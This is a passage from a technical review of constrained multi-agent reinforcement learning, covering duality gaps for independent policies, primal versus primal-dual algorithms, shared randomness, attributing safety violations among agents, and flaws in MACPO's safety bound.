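The maximum is always at a corner, where both agents choose only 0 or both choose only 1. It equals 2 + 2max(λ₁, λ₂) − (λ₁ + λ₂)/8, which is lowest when both bonuses are zero. Prices therefore give an upper bound of 2 on the reward, but independent agents can safely earn at most 5/4, so the gap is 3/4.

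In Example 1, no bonuses make (1/4, 1/4) a best response. This failure is worse than the one in the monitoring problem, where the right policy was among the best responses to one pair of bonuses.

The primal-dual algorithm therefore never produces a safe policy. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, both bonuses start at zero and both agents begin by always choosing 0. The second score is then zero, so its bonus rises and both agents switch to 1. This makes the first score zero, and they switch back to 0. Every policy in the simulation violates one of the two constraints.

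### An algorithm without prices

Chen and colleagues propose a primal algorithm, which updates the policies directly. In each round, it checks the safety scores in random order. If one misses its threshold by more than a tolerance η, all agents adjust their policies to raise that score. If none does, they adjust their policies to raise the reward. To make either adjustment, each agent multiplies each action's probability by exp(αQⁱ) and rescales. α is a step size, and Qⁱ is the expected total of the score or reward being raised if the agent takes that action now while the others follow their current policies.

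In Example 1, this algorithm converges to near (1/4, 1/4). With α = 0.001, it did so from five different starting policies, and the policies were safe after about 2,500 rounds. The proof guarantees that p and q end up within 14α of 1/4 if they start within a factor of 1.5 of each other and pq starts between 0.06 and 0.135. It also sets η to −6α, so the agents start to correct a score slightly before it reaches its threshold.

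The outcome depends heavily on the starting policy. If both agents start by choosing at random with equal probability, as is usual, neither can gain by changing its own probabilities, because the other agent matches it half of the time whatever it does. With exact estimates, the algorithm never leaves p = q = 1/2, which is safe but earns only 1.

In Example 2, the ranking of the two algorithms reverses. The agents now earn 1 only when both choose 0, and the single safety score is 1 whenever they choose the same action. The safety score's discounted total must be at least 1.8 out of a possible 2. The best policy is for both agents to always choose 0, which is also the best response to every price. The duality gap is zero, and the primal-dual algorithm finds this policy in its first round.

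The primal algorithm fails in Example 2 if p + q = 1 at the start, which again includes the case where both agents choose uniformly at random. Its updates preserve this sum, so the score never exceeds 1. If both agents start slightly above 1/2, they reach the best policy, but if both start slightly below, they move towards always choosing 1, which is safe but earns almost nothing.

### What the two guarantees are worth

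For the primal-dual algorithm, Chen and colleagues prove that after T rounds the reward falls short of the best safe reward by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T. They also state a bound on the violation:

weighted violation ≤ (a term proportional to 1/√T) + 2Δ

The first term vanishes with more training, but 2Δ remains. The theorem states this bound for a policy drawn at random from all rounds, and Example 1 contradicts that claim. If p = q = 1/2 is the policy with room to spare, the theorem's formula gives each violation a weight of about 14.7. Every policy the algorithm generates misses one threshold by 1/8, so its weighted violation is about 1.83, while the bound allows only 1.5 in the long run.

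The error is in the last step of the proof, which compares the algorithm's prices with a supposedly fixed set of prices but lets that set change from round to round. If the set stays fixed, the same argument bounds how much the scores, averaged over all rounds, violate the constraints. Example 1 is consistent with this weaker statement, since both scores average 1 as the agents switch back and forth. So when the gap is positive, the averages during training can be good even though each individual policy is unsafe.

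The guarantee for the primal algorithm doesn't involve Δ. With n agents, the violation is at most of the order of

√(n / (T(1 − γ)⁵)) + ζ / (1 − γ)²

where ζ is the largest advantage gap of any safety score. An action's advantage is how much more it brings than the policy's average action in the same state. The advantage gap is the largest possible difference between the advantage of a joint action and the sum of the advantages of its individual parts. It is zero if and only if the expected total after a joint action is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action. The shortfall in reward has a bound of the same form, with the advantage gap of the reward.

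A small advantage gap is a good reason to prefer the primal algorithm, as Chen and colleagues recommend, but a large one doesn't rule it out. In Example 1, the advantage gap of the reward is 2, so the second term of its bound is 8, although no policy can earn more than 2. The general theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee there, and the algorithm's success needed a separate proof. In theory, the primal algorithm also needs fewer samples. For a target accuracy ε, apart from the errors that never vanish, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with slightly more than 1/ε⁵ for the primal-dual algorithm.

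### Why a shared power budget has no gap

The buildings in Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' study also choose independently, yet the method relies on a price. It can use one because the problem has both separable dynamics and rewards and costs that add up over agents.

With separable dynamics, each agent i has its own occupancy measure νⁱ over its own states and actions, and its own convex set of possible measures. No other agent's behaviour changes that set. If rewards and costs also add up, the problem becomes

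maximise Σᵢ Σ rⁱνⁱ  subject to  Σᵢ Σ cⁱνⁱ ≤ budget

where each inner sum runs over agent i's states and actions. The agents pick from a product of convex sets, the objective and the constraint are linear, and the quadratic equations have disappeared. This is a linear programme, so the gap is zero. Its size grows in proportion to the number of agents, instead of exponentially.

The quadratic equations describe how often particular actions coincide, which doesn't matter in this problem. Each building's total depends only on what that building does, so a central controller that coordinated all the buildings could not do better on average.

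Separable dynamics alone do not make the objective linear. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) uses the same structure for agents with different interests, each of which picks an occupancy measure from its own set. These sets are still convex, but if two agents earn a reward for being in certain states together, the long-run average of that reward contains products of their measures.

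Approximating each agent's ideal policy with a neural network adds another error. Kahe and Kebriaei show that the resulting error in the joint policy is at most the sum of the agents' individual errors. This bound grows with the number of agents.

### Room to spare does not close the gap

Example 1 satisfies Slater's condition, since both scores reach 1/2, four times their threshold, when p = q = 1/2. The duality gap is still 3/4. Slater's condition guarantees a zero gap for convex problems, but this problem is not convex.

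A duality gap can appear even when the constraint is an ordinary shared budget. For example, two robots get one attempt to move a box, which moves only if both push. Moving it earns a reward of 1, each push uses one unit of power, and the pair may use at most one unit on average. If the robots push independently with probabilities p and q, then p + q ≤ 1, and they succeed with probability pq, which is at most 1/4. If they instead use a single fair coin toss to decide whether both push or both rest, they still use one unit on average but succeed half the time. The lowest upper bound that any price gives is also 1/2, at λ = 1/2, so the gap for independent policies is 1/4. Slater's condition holds because resting uses no power.

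Costs that depend on pairs can have the same effect when rewards are additive. Suppose two vehicles carry a load between them and each earns 1 for moving. The cost is 1 if both move, 10 if only one moves and the load falls, and 0 if neither moves, and the average cost must not exceed 1/2. The vehicles can earn a total of 1 on average if a shared coin flip decides whether both move or both stay, but only about 0.05 if each decides independently. Costs that depend on pairs don't always create a gap, as Example 2 shows.

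Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, claimed strong duality for teams whose members randomise independently, and a price that attains it under Slater's condition. Their proof needs a convex set, but the set of independent mixtures it uses is not convex, because a mixture of two of them is generally not independent. Khan and Subramanian (2025), in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, later wrote that the set of occupancy measures is generally non-convex and that strong duality may fail, citing Example 1 among others.

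Example 1 doesn't quite refute the earlier theorem, because that theorem allows policies with memory. Agents that can count steps could both choose 0 at even steps and 1 at odd steps. They would always match and earn 2, with safety scores of 4/3 and 2/3. The box does refute the theorem, because it allows only one attempt and the agents can't coordinate by counting steps.

### Shared randomness and its price

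Letting the agents share a random draw removes the gap. Chen and colleagues show why in their proof. At any fixed price, the agents face a team problem without constraints, for which a deterministic policy is optimal, so sharing a random draw wouldn't help them. The dual value is therefore the same whether or not the agents share a draw, and agents that share one can reach it. The duality gap is exactly the reward that independent agents lose because they can't correlate their actions.

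The coin is useful because of the constraint. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) proves that in a one-shot team problem without constraints, shared randomness that carries no information about the environment doesn't help. The average over several draws can't beat the best of them, so the team may as well always use that one. With a constraint, always using the best draw may be unsafe, as pushing the box every time would be.

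Khan and Subramanian show that when agents see different things, it is enough for them to share a single random draw before the start, which picks one deterministic policy for each agent from a joint distribution. With finitely many possible observations, this achieves as much as a coordinator who sees the information common to all agents and repeatedly sends each one a rule for using its private information. The agents need either a common source of randomness or a message, for instance from one agent that makes the draw and tells the rest.

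The only communication needed can thus be one random seed that the designer installs in every agent. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) defines correlated policies this way, with all agents using the same draw throughout an episode. Such policies are common in games where agents have different rewards. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the learning algorithms with the strongest guarantees for these games return policies that need a shared seed when they are run.

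A single draw, however, guarantees safety only on average over runs. If the agents in Example 1 draw "both always choose 0", the second safety score is zero for the entire run. A fresh draw at every step spreads the risk within each run, but the agents then have to stay synchronised. If one of them misses a step and reads the wrong part of the random sequence, their actions no longer match reliably.

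### Prices that keep moving

Agents can also alternate between policies over time. The switching that ruined the primal-dual algorithm in Example 1 is harmless if the agents keep switching during operation. They always match, and each safety score averages 1/2 per step, well above its threshold, which works out to 1/16 per step. For a group, the moving prices of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues can therefore achieve averages that no fixed product policy can.

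*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents with different rewards. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy while the constraints still hold. The constraints apply to long-run averages and may depend on every agent's actions. In one example, two hunters can catch a stag together or hares alone, but have to spend part of their time resting.

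The method turns the constrained game into a series of Lagrangian games, ordinary games in which the current multipliers add the constraints to each agent's reward. It repeats three steps:

1. An oracle, meaning any solver for games without constraints, returns an equilibrium of the current Lagrangian game.
2. The agents play these policies for a fixed number of steps and record how far they miss or exceed each requirement.
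3. They raise the multipliers of requirements that they missed and lower the others, which defines the next game.

Das and colleagues prove that the resulting run meets the constraints with probability 1, and that the whole sequence of policies is an equilibrium of the original game. Here too, the updates must continue in operation. The approach doesn't need strong duality, which they note fails even in constrained potential games, where a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its own policy.

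Most of the difficulty is now in the oracle, because finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium is computationally hard in general. Das and colleagues do not address their method's running time. Their numerical test uses agents with identical rewards, a case for which better solvers exist.

Adjusting prices can also fail if the oracle returns the wrong equilibrium. In Example 1, "both always choose 0" remains an equilibrium however large the bonus on the second score, because an agent that switches alone only breaks the match. If the oracle kept returning that equilibrium, the bonus would rise forever without changing the agents' behavior. Adjusting prices works in this example only if the oracle returns the equilibrium that is best for the team at the current prices.

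All agents also have to switch at the same time, so disagreement about prices can do more damage here than with a shared power budget. In Example 1, if the agents disagree about which bonus is larger, one chooses 0 while the other chooses 1, and they earn nothing and score nothing on either constraint until their prices agree again.

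## Working out each agent's share of a common violation

A penalty weight determines how heavily a violation counts, but not which agent should change its behaviour. In the package task of Zheng and colleagues, for example, one of the three robots may have to push the package sideways past an obstacle while the other two keep pushing forwards. If the package hits the obstacle, penalising every robot equally discourages whatever each one was doing, including the forward pushes that the team needs. The robots then make conflicting corrections and get stuck.

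A common penalty still pushes each policy in the right direction on average. If the robots explore independently, the effects of the other robots' actions cancel out over many trials, though larger teams need more trials. Suppose each of n robots independently adds a random amount to the cost, with the same variance. A robot's own actions then explain only 1/n of the variation in the penalty, which is a third with three robots and 0.2% with 500. Detecting that effect takes roughly n times as many trials as with one robot. Ling, Singh and colleagues (2022) report in *Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Population* that standard price methods do poorly in large groups because they don't identify the agents that contribute most to a violation.

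### From credit to blame

Researchers first studied this problem for rewards. A difference reward compares the team's reward with the reward the team would have earned if one agent had taken some default action. This requires an extra simulation for each agent and a choice of default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both by training a central critic Q(s, a), which estimates the team's future reward for any joint action. An agent's credit is the estimate for the actual joint action minus the average estimate over all actions the agent might have chosen, weighted by their probabilities, with the other agents' actions fixed. In battles from the video game StarCraft, this method beat other ways of training with a critic, and the best teams were competitive with central controllers that saw the whole battlefield.

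The same kind of comparison can assign blame for a violation, but the amounts may not add up to the cost. If two cars crash because both entered a junction, either could have prevented it by waiting, so each gets the whole blame. If two robots push a package into an obstacle and either push was enough to cause the collision, neither robot could have prevented it alone, so neither gets any blame. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives each car and each robot half. It averages an agent's contribution over all subsets of the other agents. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) applies it to team rewards. With n agents, an exact calculation covers 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets per agent, or 524,288 when n is 20. For safety violations, Kushwaha and colleagues could cite only initial work in their survey.

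### Dividing the worst violation

SafeDiSTL, the method of Zheng and colleagues, starts from the safety margin of a whole episode. The designer writes the joint constraint in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that extend over time. In the package task, the package must always stay at least 2 cm away from every obstacle. The margin gⱼ is its distance from obstacle j minus those 2 cm. The margin of the episode, known as its robustness ρ, is the smallest value that occurs at any time for any obstacle:

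ρ = minₜ minⱼ gⱼ(sₜ₊₁)

The episode's cost is max(0, −ρ), the depth of its worst violation.

The algorithm then spreads this cost over time. A time step adds to the cost only if its violation is worse than any before, and then only by the difference, Δcₜ. If the package is 0, 1, 3, 2 and 3 cm too close in five successive steps, the steps add 0, 1, 2, 0 and 0 cm, which sum to the worst violation of 3 cm. Staying too close adds nothing further, which suits a fragile package but not harm that builds up, such as hours of congestion. The cost of a position also depends on the past, so during training the cost critics receive the worst violation so far as an input.

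To divide Δcₜ among the robots, the algorithm calculates how sensitive the episode's margin is to each robot's action:

zᵢ,ₜ = ‖∂(−ρ̃) / ∂aᵢ,ₜ‖

This is the size of the derivative with respect to robot i's action at time t, with all other recorded actions fixed. It requires a differentiable simulator, in which the algorithm can trace how a small change in one force alters all later positions. The symbol ρ̃ stands for a smoothed version of ρ, because the exact minimum can depend on a single moment and a single obstacle. With n robots, robot i's charge is

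c̃ᵢ,ₜ = n · Δcₜ · zᵢ,ₜ / (z₁,ₜ + … + zₙ,ₜ)

Suppose the worst violation grows by 0.2 and the three robots' sensitivities are 6, 3 and 1. Their shares are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their charges are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06. The mean charge is 0.2, the same as each robot's charge under equal shares. If all sensitivities are zero, the algorithm uses equal shares.

Each robot learns from the team's reward advantage minus λ times its own cost advantage, which is estimated from its shares of the violation. Through this estimate, a share also affects what the robot learns about its earlier decisions. The weight λ follows the actual worst violation, averaged over episodes. Errors in the shares can therefore misdirect a robot's learning, but they can't stop λ from responding to a violation. The robots need the shares only during training.

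### Influence is not the same as blame

The size of a derivative shows how much a robot could have changed the outcome, but not whether it made things better or worse. If one robot pushes the package towards the obstacle and another pushes it away with equal effect, both receive the same penalty. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It probably matters less than it seems to, because learning depends on whether a penalty is higher or lower than usual. A robot that pushes the package away reduces the violation and therefore its own penalty, so its policy still shifts towards such pushes. The shares mainly concentrate learning on the robots whose actions affect the violation.

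A robot can also reduce its charge by shifting the cost to the others. If it lets go of the package, its sensitivity falls to almost zero and its teammates are charged more. Each robot learns only from its own charge, so it may learn to let go even if the total is no lower. In the package task, the shared reward includes a term for pushing together, which discourages this. More generally, Zheng and colleagues note that preserving the total cost doesn't make the learning signal an unbiased estimate of the original one. The method introduces some bias, but makes the signal depend less on what the other robots happened to do.

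Timing is another source of error, because the shares of Δcₜ depend on the actions at time t, when the violation grew. If one robot steered the package towards the obstacle early on, but a second robot had more influence when the package came too close, the second robot is assigned a larger share. Training then discourages the second robot's earlier decisions instead of the first robot's, which caused the problem.

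The method requires differentiable dynamics, which limits its practical use, especially where objects collide and forces change abruptly. Zheng and colleagues used a simulator with softened contacts. They suggest that, without such a simulator, researchers could estimate the derivatives by rerunning the simulation with slightly different actions. Three robots with two force components each would need at least six partial reruns for every time step at which the worst violation grows.

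### Tests with three to six agents

Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with three other algorithms, using six random seeds for each. MAPPO, a standard algorithm for teams, optimizes only the reward. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for the common cost. MACPO updates one agent's policy at a time while limiting the estimated cost. The researchers also tested four variants of SafeDiSTL that give agents equal shares and differ in how they measure the cost and adjust the penalty.

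In the package task, each trained team faced 500 test episodes with one, two or three obstacles. In the navigation task, four robots had to pass through two narrow openings without losing radio contact. The table gives the safe-success rate, the percentage of episodes in which the team reached its goal and never violated the joint constraint:

| Method | Package, 1 obstacle | Package, 2 obstacles | Package, 3 obstacles | Navigation |
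|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 8.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 32.8 |
| Equal shares, best variant | 5.6 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 12.0 |
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6 | 16.2 | 3.5 | 43.9 |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL's success rate is five times that of MAPPO-Lagrangian and four times that of MAPPO, which ignores the constraint, although nearly two thirds of SafeDiSTL's episodes still failed. With three obstacles, its lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian is only 1.3 percentage points, which is too small to be reliable given standard deviations across seeds of 2.3 and 1.0 points. SafeDiSTL also kept the package clear less often with three obstacles, in 17.4% of episodes compared with 21.2%.

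The comparison with MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO doesn't isolate the effect of the shares. Those two methods train a separate network for each agent and count violations at every step, while SafeDiSTL trains one network for all agents and counts a violation only when it is worse than any before it. The version of MAPPO-Lagrangian in these tests also resets its Lagrange multiplier each time it updates an agent, so the multiplier can't build up over training as it does in the primal-dual method.

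The variants with equal shares are a better test because they use the same network as SafeDiSTL, and two of them also use the same cost. With one obstacle, those two kept the package clear in about 75% of episodes, not far below SafeDiSTL's 82%, but they reached the goal in at most 8.4%, compared with 42.2% for SafeDiSTL. This is the deadlock from the example and good evidence that unequal shares help in this task.

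MACPO never delivered the package. It did control costs in a separate comparison by Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, on tasks in which several agents move one simulated robot under a speed limit. The average final cost was 6.9 for MACPO and 1.5 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, compared with 525 for MAPPO. But MACPO's best reward within the budget was less than half that of MAPPO-Lagrangian, so its caution reduced its reward there too.

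In the navigation task, SafeDiSTL was no safer than MAPPO-Lagrangian. It kept radio contact in 54.7% of episodes, compared with 56.6%, but it reached the goal in 71.9%, compared with 53.0%. The shares may help because the longest link in the network connects only two robots. Those two should be assigned most of the violation, while the others can carry on. Of the four variants with equal shares, one kept contact in 90% of episodes but reached the goal in only 13%, and the other three lost contact in at least 88%. But MAPPO-Lagrangian did better than all four, so separate networks or one-at-a-time updates may also help in this task.

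The third task has six agents, each controlling how quickly traffic from its district enters a shared city centre. The centre may hold at most about 8,786 vehicles. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as MAPPO and spent 0.3% as much time above the limit. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian also nearly eliminated overloads, but completed only 47.6% and 42.5% as many trips as MAPPO.

Unequal shares can't explain this lead. The variant with equal shares, the same cost and a simple price update completed more trips than SafeDiSTL (78.6% as many as MAPPO) and spent 0.5% as much time above the limit as MAPPO. Equal charges are probably close to correct here because every vehicle contributes equally to the number in the centre and the six districts are similar. With the package and the radio network, each robot's influence can vary greatly from moment to moment.

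### A second policy that restores the constraints

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *DeCOM*, divide the task within each agent. A base policy learns from the reward alone. It proposes an action bᵢ and sends it to the agent's neighbours. A perturbation policy gᵢ then corrects the proposal to help the team meet its constraints, which are limits on average costs across the team:

aᵢ = bᵢ + ω · gᵢ(oᵢ, bᵢ, neighbours' proposals)

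Here oᵢ is the agent's observation and ω scales the correction. There is no price. The perturbation policies learn by reducing

max(0, expected cost − limit)²

for whichever constraint the team currently violates most.

To work out what each agent should change, DeCOM trains a central critic to estimate the team's cost for any joint action. The derivative of this estimate with respect to one agent's action gives the direction of that agent's correction. Unlike SafeDiSTL's shares, these derivatives keep their sign, so an agent that is raising the cost gets a different correction from one that is lowering it. They also come from a learned critic instead of a differentiable simulator, though a poor critic will produce poor corrections.

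Exchanging proposals also helps the agents coordinate after training. If the proposals are random, an agent can respond to its neighbour's draw, much as two agents can respond to a shared coin toss. However, this requires them to exchange messages at every time step.

Yang and colleagues prove a convergence result for the perturbation policies while the base policies stay fixed. With a small enough step size τ and a cap G on the size of each gradient, the squared excess comes within

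(2ε + τG²) / (2F)

of its lowest possible value. Here ε is an accuracy that the designer chooses, and F is 1 unless the cap takes effect, in which case it is smaller. The number of steps is at most (distance)²/(2τε), where the distance is how far the initial parameters are from the nearest best ones. For example, if some set of corrections meets every limit, ε = 0.005, τG² = 0.01 and F = 1 give a squared excess of at most 0.01. The team's cost then exceeds its limit by no more than 0.1.

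Chen and colleagues object that this result doesn't describe the full algorithm, in which the base policies keep changing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments for that case. The omission matters because the two kinds of policy can work against each other. The base policies ignore cost, so each of their updates can undo part of the last correction. They also learn from the reward of the corrected action, so they could learn to exaggerate their proposals until the correction has little effect.

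Even with fixed base policies, the stated conditions seem too weak for the theorem. They require the squared excess to be smooth in the parameters but don't require it to be convex. Gradient descent on a smooth nonconvex function can stop in a local minimum where the violation is still large, even though better parameters exist. Convexity is not a realistic assumption for neural networks.

The largest test uses 500 vehicles and about a million ride orders from the Chinese city of Chengdu. Each vehicle decides where to go to find its next passenger. The constraints cap the mismatch between idle vehicles and orders at 90 and the inequality of drivers' incomes at 60. DeCOM reached 89.1 and 63.0, so it met the first limit and narrowly missed the second, although Yang and colleagues write that it satisfied both. A method with prices reached 103.2 and 82.5. When the vehicles didn't share their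 proposals, DeCOM missed both limits, with 97.3 and 70.4 in the better of two versions.

DeCOM also earned 1.8% more revenue than an algorithm without constraints. Constraints can't raise the maximum revenue a fleet can earn, so either the unconstrained algorithm earned less than it could have, or the shared proposals gave DeCOM an advantage unrelated to safety.

The results in the three smaller environments were mixed. In a game where four agents collect treasure and have to limit their time in three unsafe regions, DeCOM met all three limits. A version of DeCOM without messages also met them and earned more reward, probably because an agent can avoid a region without knowing what the others will do. In another version of the game, the limit required the agents to travel exactly equal distances, and no method came close. In the last environment, sensors turn to follow moving objects, and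 the cost of turning is limited to 20. DeCOM's cost was 58.9, and no other method met the limit either.

### Attribution in larger teams

The six traffic agents seem to be the largest team on which anyone has tested attribution by sensitivity. Calculating the derivatives shouldn't be the main obstacle to using it on larger teams, because a single backward pass through a differentiable simulator gives them for every agent. But the penalties become more extreme as the team grows. Suppose two robots in a population of 1,000 collide, the worst violation grows by 0.2 and both have equal influence. Each receives a penalty of 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100, and the other 998 receive none. The mean penalty is still 0.2, but such large, rare penalties could make learning unstable.

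*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trains a neural network to simulate the environment and predict each agent's cost. It averages these predictions into one team cost with one penalty weight, so it doesn't separate the agents' contributions when the environment assigns the cost of a common violation to every agent. The method learns from less experience. In StarCraft battles with a limit on casualties, it had lower costs than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 23 of 24 combinations of task and limit after the same number of interactions. But it met only 5 of the 12 limits that allowed some casualties, and no method met a limit of zero.

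A simulator of this kind could still help with attribution. It consists of neural networks, so for continuous actions it could supply the derivatives that SafeDiSTL needs when the real dynamics aren't differentiable. Neither paper tests this combination.

In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) assign rewards and costs to pairs of agents and test with up to ten agents. Ling and colleagues address much larger populations, but they assume that interactions depend only on how many agents of each type there are.

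## Updating many policies without using the same safety margin twice

Agents can exceed a joint budget even if each knows exactly how much it contributes to the cost. Suppose the budget is 10, the joint cost is 6, and two agents each plan a policy change that adds 3. Each agent calculates that its own change would bring the cost to 9, so it goes ahead. The cost rises to 12 because both agents relied on the same margin of 4.

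The agents can avoid this by taking turns, so that the later agent starts from a cost of 9 and can add at most 1. They can also split the margin beforehand and add at most 2 each, or both propose an update and carry out only the better one. All three methods slow learning in large groups. With a thousand agents, taking turns requires a thousand successive updates per round (fewer if only agents that affect one another have to wait). Equal shares of the margin would be 0.004 each, and accepting only one proposal per round discards the other 999.

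### Taking turns

In each round, MACPO, the algorithm of Gu and colleagues for teams with a common reward and separate budgets, updates the agents' policies one at a time, in random order. The method relies on an identity for the advantage of a joint action, or joint advantage:

A(s, a¹, …, aⁿ) = A¹(s, a¹) + A²(s, a¹, a²) + … + Aⁿ(s, a¹, …, aⁿ)

Each term is the gain from one agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it and the current policies of the agents after it. Suppose the team expects a total reward of 5. If agent 1's new action raises this to 7 and agent 2's new action then lowers it to 6, the terms are 2 and −1, and the joint advantage is 1. Agent 2's action might have looked like an improvement under agent 1's old policy. Since agent 2 takes the new policy into account, it can avoid the loss by keeping its current policy. The identity holds for any reward because the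 intermediate totals cancel.

To keep costs within the budgets, MACPO also limits how far the policies move. It uses this bound for each agent i:

new cost of i ≤ old cost of i + Lᵢ + νᵢ(D¹ + … + Dⁿ)

Lᵢ is the expected effect of agent i's own new policy in the states that the team currently visits. Dʰ measures how much agent h's policy changes. It is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the agent's old and new policies in any state. The factor νᵢ equals 4γ·max|Aᵢ|/(1 − γ)², where Aᵢ is agent i's cost advantage. An agent may only choose a policy that keeps this bound within its own budget and within everyone else's, so each update reduces the margin left for the agents that update later.

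According to the theorem, the team's reward never falls from one round to the next, and every agent stays within its budgets after every round. The pseudocode allows an unsafe starting policy, but the proof requires a safe one.

The permitted steps are tiny. If γ is 0.99 and the largest cost advantage is 1, ν is 39,600, so with a margin of 4, the divergences of all agents in a round can add up to at most 0.0001. A single agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability would use this total by raising the probability of one action from 50% to 50.7%. If a hundred agents divided it equally, each could raise that probability to 50.07%.

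### An effect that the bound leaves out

The bound doesn't hold in general, because it omits some of the effects that agents have on one another's costs. Suppose car 2 runs a red light with probability p, creating a hazard that adds one unit to car 1's cost at the next step, whatever car 1 does. All of car 1's actions then have a cost advantage of zero, so L₁ and ν₁ are both zero, and the bound implies that car 1's cost can't rise. But if car 2 raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, car 1's expected cost rises ninefold. If car 2 earns a reward for running the light, MACPO's safety conditions don't stop it from doing so more and more often.

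The proof of the bound wrongly replaces the cost advantage of the joint action with that of agent i's action alone, averaged over the other agents' old policies. This replacement is valid only if the other agents keep those policies. Smaller steps don't solve the problem, because the missing effect shrinks in proportion to the policy change, while the divergence shrinks with its square.

This can be fixed because the identity for the joint advantage holds for costs as well as rewards. Each agent would have to estimate how its policy change affects every agent's cost, given the changes already made in that round. This adds one estimate per agent when there is a single joint cost, but as many as a million estimates per round when a thousand agents have separate budgets.

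### From the theorem to a working algorithm

Finding the largest divergence in any state is impractical when there are many states, so the practical version of MACPO limits the average divergence over sampled states to a fixed value δ. It approximates rewards and costs linearly and the divergence quadratically, and uses these approximations to calculate a step. It then shrinks the step until the sampled data show a higher reward and costs within the budgets, or until it reaches a fixed number of attempts.

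If no step passes this test, the agent makes a recovery step that ignores reward. For an agent with one budget, the update is

θ ← θ − αʲ √(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

where θ stands for the parameters of its policy network, b is the gradient of its cost, and H is the matrix in the quadratic approximation of the divergence. The square root makes the step just large enough to reach the limit δ, and αʲ shrinks it if necessary.

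Sampling errors and curvature can cause the working version to accept an unsafe policy. It also no longer tracks how much of the margin earlier agents have used. Each agent's safety check starts from the cost measured at the beginning of the round. If the designer gives both agents in the opening example the joint cost as their own, the second still calculates 6 + 3 = 9, and the total still reaches 12, even though they took turns. In practice, δ keeps each change small, and the next round starts from the new cost, so a small team probably exceeds the limit only slightly and briefly, but in a large team the small excesses add up.

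MAPPO-Lagrangian, the other algorithm in the same paper, also updates agents in random order but replaces the safety test with a penalty. It limits policy changes by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. This avoids the matrix H, whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters. The penalty weight restarts from zero at every agent's update, so in the original tests it had only five steps to rise. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too few early in training, and their theorem doesn't cover this algorithm.

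In 2021 there was no public test suite for safe multi-agent learning, so Gu and colleagues built two, in which agents control different parts of simulated robots. In one task, a robot has to walk along a corridor and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it falls over or comes within 1.8 metres of a wall. Over five random seeds, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both brought costs close to zero, even from unsafe starting policies, while three algorithms without constraints largely violated them. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally got higher rewards than MACPO, as it did in later reruns by other researchers, but neither ever got higher rewards than the best unconstrained algorithm. The cost in the corridor depends on the position of the whole robot, so the agents in effect shared it. Not recording how much of the safety margin had been used evidently did no lasting harm in such small teams. The group later published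 a journal paper, *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (2023).

### Agents with their own interests

Drivers and electricity producers don't have a common reward. Most guarantees for such agents concern potential games, in which a single function Φ, the potential, tracks what each agent gains by changing its own policy:

Rᵢ(πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) − Rᵢ(π̃ⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) = Φ(πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) − Φ(π̃ⁱ, π⁻ⁱ)

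Here π⁻ⁱ is the policies of all agents except i. For a team with a common reward, Φ is that reward. If each agent's reward depends only on its own behaviour, Φ is the sum of the rewards. A constrained potential game adds a limit on a cost that depends on everyone's policies. *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that every finite Markov game has at least an approximate potential, with error α. The result doesn't include safety constraints and is useful only when α is small.

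The usual goal in a constrained game is a generalised Nash equilibrium. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this as a set of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy to another that is feasible given the other agents' policies.

Such an equilibrium can waste much of a budget's value. In the earlier example of two agents that share 8 units of power, the best division is 2 and 6 units, with a total utility of 36. But 0 and 8 is also a generalised Nash equilibrium, because the first agent can't use any power without exceeding the limit. So is 4 and 4, and both have a total utility of only 32.

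### Accepting one change per round

Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, avoid Lagrange multipliers because of the duality gap. Their algorithm starts from a safe joint policy. In each round, every agent solves an ordinary single-agent constrained problem to find its best safe policy while the others keep theirs. Only the agent with the largest improvement then changes its policy. The algorithm stops when no agent can improve by more than ε/2.

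Every policy the group adopts is safe, because the agent that changes has checked the joint cost against the policies the others follow. Each change raises the potential by more than ε/2. With rewards between 0 and 1 over H time steps, the potential can rise by at most nH, so the algorithm needs at most 2nH/ε rounds. Each round involves n single-agent problems, so the worst-case work grows with the square of the number of agents.

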